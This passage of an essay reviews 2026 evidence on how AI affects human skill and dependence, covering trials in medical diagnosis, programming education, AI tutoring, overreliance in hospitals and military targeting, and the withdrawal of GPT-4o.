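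Whether lost skill matters also depends on how often doctors will have to work alone. The best evidence of benefit in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and medical diagnosis, comes from trials in which the AI stayed on. In a trial with 685 patients, software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand and reduced scan-reading work by 44 percent. A patient has good reason to care more about what the doctor and the software find together than about what the doctor would find alone.

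This is ordinary division of labor, and doctors already rely on laboratories for blood tests they couldn't do themselves. It becomes a loss of control only if nobody can tell when the software has failed, or if clinics can't work when it fails. Sánchez classes the Polish result as a signal from a single study, not as something researchers have demonstrated.

Software may even help people learn to perform colonoscopies, though the evidence is limited. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI later did better colonoscopies. But the study included only six doctors, so one unusually good trainee could account for much of the difference.

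### Beginners who let AI write the code

Unlike experienced doctors, who already had a skill to lose, people who are still learning may never acquire one. The evidence of harm is stronger for learners, because researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without AI.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 mostly junior programmers to work with Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Then everyone took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had worked with the assistant averaged 50 percent, and the others averaged 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most for checking what an AI has written. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference small enough to be due to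 chance.

Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. Anthropic sells AI for programming, so the company published a result that hardly helps its sales. The result is also more encouraging than the averages suggest, because the programmers used the assistant in very different ways. Anthropic gives these figures:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
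|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those who had no AI, and took no longer to finish. So using AI need not reduce people's understanding. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

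Balepur and colleagues tested whether people understood their own code. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe in which each player makes two moves at a time. Some students had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that would only explain the language and show short general examples, so they had to write the program themselves.

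The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they then did much worse on 12 questions about the code they had just handed in. In a follow-up task, every student had to add features to their own program using the chatbot instead of the agent. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started from a more complete program. When the researchers allowed for this, the students who had written their own code did better, though they had the advantage of already being used to the chatbot.

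Novice students who used the agent handed in code as good as the expert students' code but understood it less well. A teacher or employer who saw only the finished page could not have told the two groups apart. Students who pasted in the instructions and accepted every edit without review tended to understand the least.

This is very close to what Winner called utilization. It is also a small case of concealed complexity, although the students could still have found out how their programs worked by reading the files. They no longer had to do this to get a program, even though the agent showed them each change and summarized what it had done.

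Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, so users have less reason to step in and correct them and would probably learn less from doing so.

Experiments that last an hour or two can't show what happens over years, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of practice with AI generally improved more slowly, except those who had appeared on team lists for the leading international student contests. AI may not have caused the slower improvement, because nobody assigned these users to practice with it and less serious ones may have used it more. Among users who started in the AI era and reached the main university contest, those who had shifted further towards AI-assisted practice did better in competition without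 AI. Selection probably explains this, since entrants have to qualify by their own skill, and people who had let AI do their practice for them would not get that far.

### Work that nobody in the room understands

One might reply that programmers do not need to understand code that works. Few of them can read the machine instructions their programs become, and they have never needed to. On this view, the students who used the agent had moved from writing code to supervising the work, as managers do.

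That is a fair description of an experienced programmer who delegates a routine job and could check the result, but a less convincing one of the beginners. Earlier divisions of labor worked because somebody still had the skill. A passenger doesn't need to understand jet engines, because mechanics do. If junior programmers become senior ones by solving problems that AI now solves for them, fewer people may be able to check the work later. AI may get good enough to check it instead, but then people would have to trust AI for both the work and the check.

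A company would find this hard to notice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of how people use AI show them using abilities they already have, but not whether beginners are acquiring any. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper adds that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI. But under the new rules nobody may submit more than five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. By November 2026 the conference had received 1,665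 submissions, compared with about 800 in earlier years.

The committee did not measure how many authors fail to understand their papers, and a large increase in submissions could have other causes. Its rules look more like an attempt to prevent dependence on AI than evidence of it. To preserve understanding, the committee decided that authors should be able to explain their results, even where a computer can check that a proof is correct. But an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, much as schools learned to teach to the test.

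### Three trials of AI tutors

Trials of AI tutors in 2026 found a clear gain, a small gain and a loss.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. In half of the classes, chosen at random, teachers used the company's Gemini model in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked through it in pairs with the AI, and then the class discussed what they had learned. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests, which showed a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

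The statistical range around this result runs from almost no effect to nearly twice the measured effect. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of the devices, the pair work and the students' excitement, which teachers noticed when students rushed to class for the sessions. Google itself says that the teachers were as essential to the program as Gemini. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so AI there may have added instruction that students would not otherwise have had.

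In the Tennessee trial, students in the chosen grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that this is about what one would expect from Khan Academy's exercises without any AI. That makes sense because the students seldom used the tutor, so the gain is better evidence for regular practice than for AI. The program cost only about $15 per student per year, so even a small gain may be worth having.

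The loss was at an American university, where Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, studied the courses of 30 instructors and compared sections of the same course. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. This loss is larger than the gain in Sierra Leone, but final grades measure learning less directly than the test used there, because they depend on how a course assesses its students.

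The results are compatible if the outcome depends on what students do with the AI. In Sierra Leone, a teacher planned the lesson around it, while students in Tennessee could ignore it and mostly did. An earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Oreopoulos and Low describe, compared two versions of the same model. High school students who could ask GPT-4 for anything solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm. So the same technology can teach people or leave them less capable, and the people who designed and supervised it controlled which version students used. That supports Feenberg's case for redesign more than the idea that technology follows its own course.

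In some of these studies, people who started with more knowledge or skill also fared better. In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Among the students with coding agents, those who knew more beforehand understood more of what the agent had written. On Codeforces, only the strongest competitors seemed unharmed by AI-assisted practice. If this pattern holds more widely, AI will help knowledgeable people become more capable while others become more reliant on it. Some people may remain much better able than others to direct the systems around them, whereas Winner wrote as though nearly everyone would be equally ignorant of those systems.

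### Trusting the machine when it is wrong

A person can keep a skill and still not use it, because it seems easier or safer to agree with the machine. Sánchez finds several studies in which doctors did worse when AI misled them. People reading scans were much less accurate when software missed a cancer or made a wrong suggestion. In another experiment, bad advice from a model misled even doctors trained to use AI critically. Most of this evidence comes from small studies or artificial settings, so it shows that deference can happen but not how often it harms patients.

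But deferring too little can also be a mistake. One of the trials in the review gave doctors written cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 percent, so the doctors would have done better on this test if they had accepted its answers.

People often can't tell when to trust an AI system because they don't find out how well it performs. The review includes a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it performed poorly. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, it gave the higher score to the right patient only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Hospitals had not discovered this through routine use.

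Deference to AI matters most where mistakes kill people. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) covers the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven, Palantir's AI targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

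Of the three explanations, only the third is about deference to software. Outdated intelligence could have misled officers even if they had chosen every target by hand. If someone ignored a warning, then at least one person knew enough but lacked authority or wasn't heard. Palantir's denial does not rule out the third explanation, because people can rely too heavily on software that works exactly as its makers intended. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, or whether all of them are.

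The pace is at least consistent with Elkus's account of fighting at machine speed. A thousand targets in a day is one every minute and a half. That rate shows how much checking there was to do, but not how long anyone spent on the school, because many people work at the same time. Commanders chose that pace and could have struck fewer targets. It would be a mistake to excuse them because of the software, as Lieutenant Calley was nearly excused because of the army's machinery.

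### Who can stop using it?

Being unable to stop using a technology is the kind of dependence that matters most to Winner's theory, and researchers have studied it least. The closest thing to a public test among consumers came by accident in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Some users had grown fond of GPT-4o's warm manner, and a few compared its removal to losing a friend. They complained so much that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, but the company withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

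The protest shows that some people were strongly attached to GPT-4o, but not how many, because users who didn't care had no reason to write in. It also shows that OpenAI was in control. The company needed its subscribers enough to give way once, but it later withdrew the model anyway. Users could leave ChatGPT whenever they liked, but they could not keep the model they wanted to stay for. They were more like viewers whose favorite program has been cancelled than a household that can't do without electricity, although GPT-4o, unlike a television program, had replied to them.

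Businesses can also become dependent on the models they build their products on. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees warned about American companies that use Chinese AI models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairmen consider this a security risk and say that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American alternatives.

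This is Collingridge's advice to act before a technology becomes entrenched. The estimate comes from politicians who were arguing for restrictions, so it is not independent evidence of how long removal would take. But it is plausible, because engineers who adopt a model adjust their instructions, tests and other software to its behavior, and they would have to find and redo all of that work.

In one respect, these companies have more control than ChatGPT's users. The models they use are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make them work and run them on their own machines. A Chinese developer can stop releasing new versions, but it can't take back the old ones. A company that can only reach its model over the internet loses access if the provider withdraws it.

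Replacing the Chinese models would also leave the companies just as dependent on AI, much as switching to unleaded petrol left drivers dependent on their cars. A company could spend several years replacing a Chinese model with an American one without learning whether it could do without either. To find out, it would have to switch off its AI for a few days, with warning and a backup, and record what work stopped.
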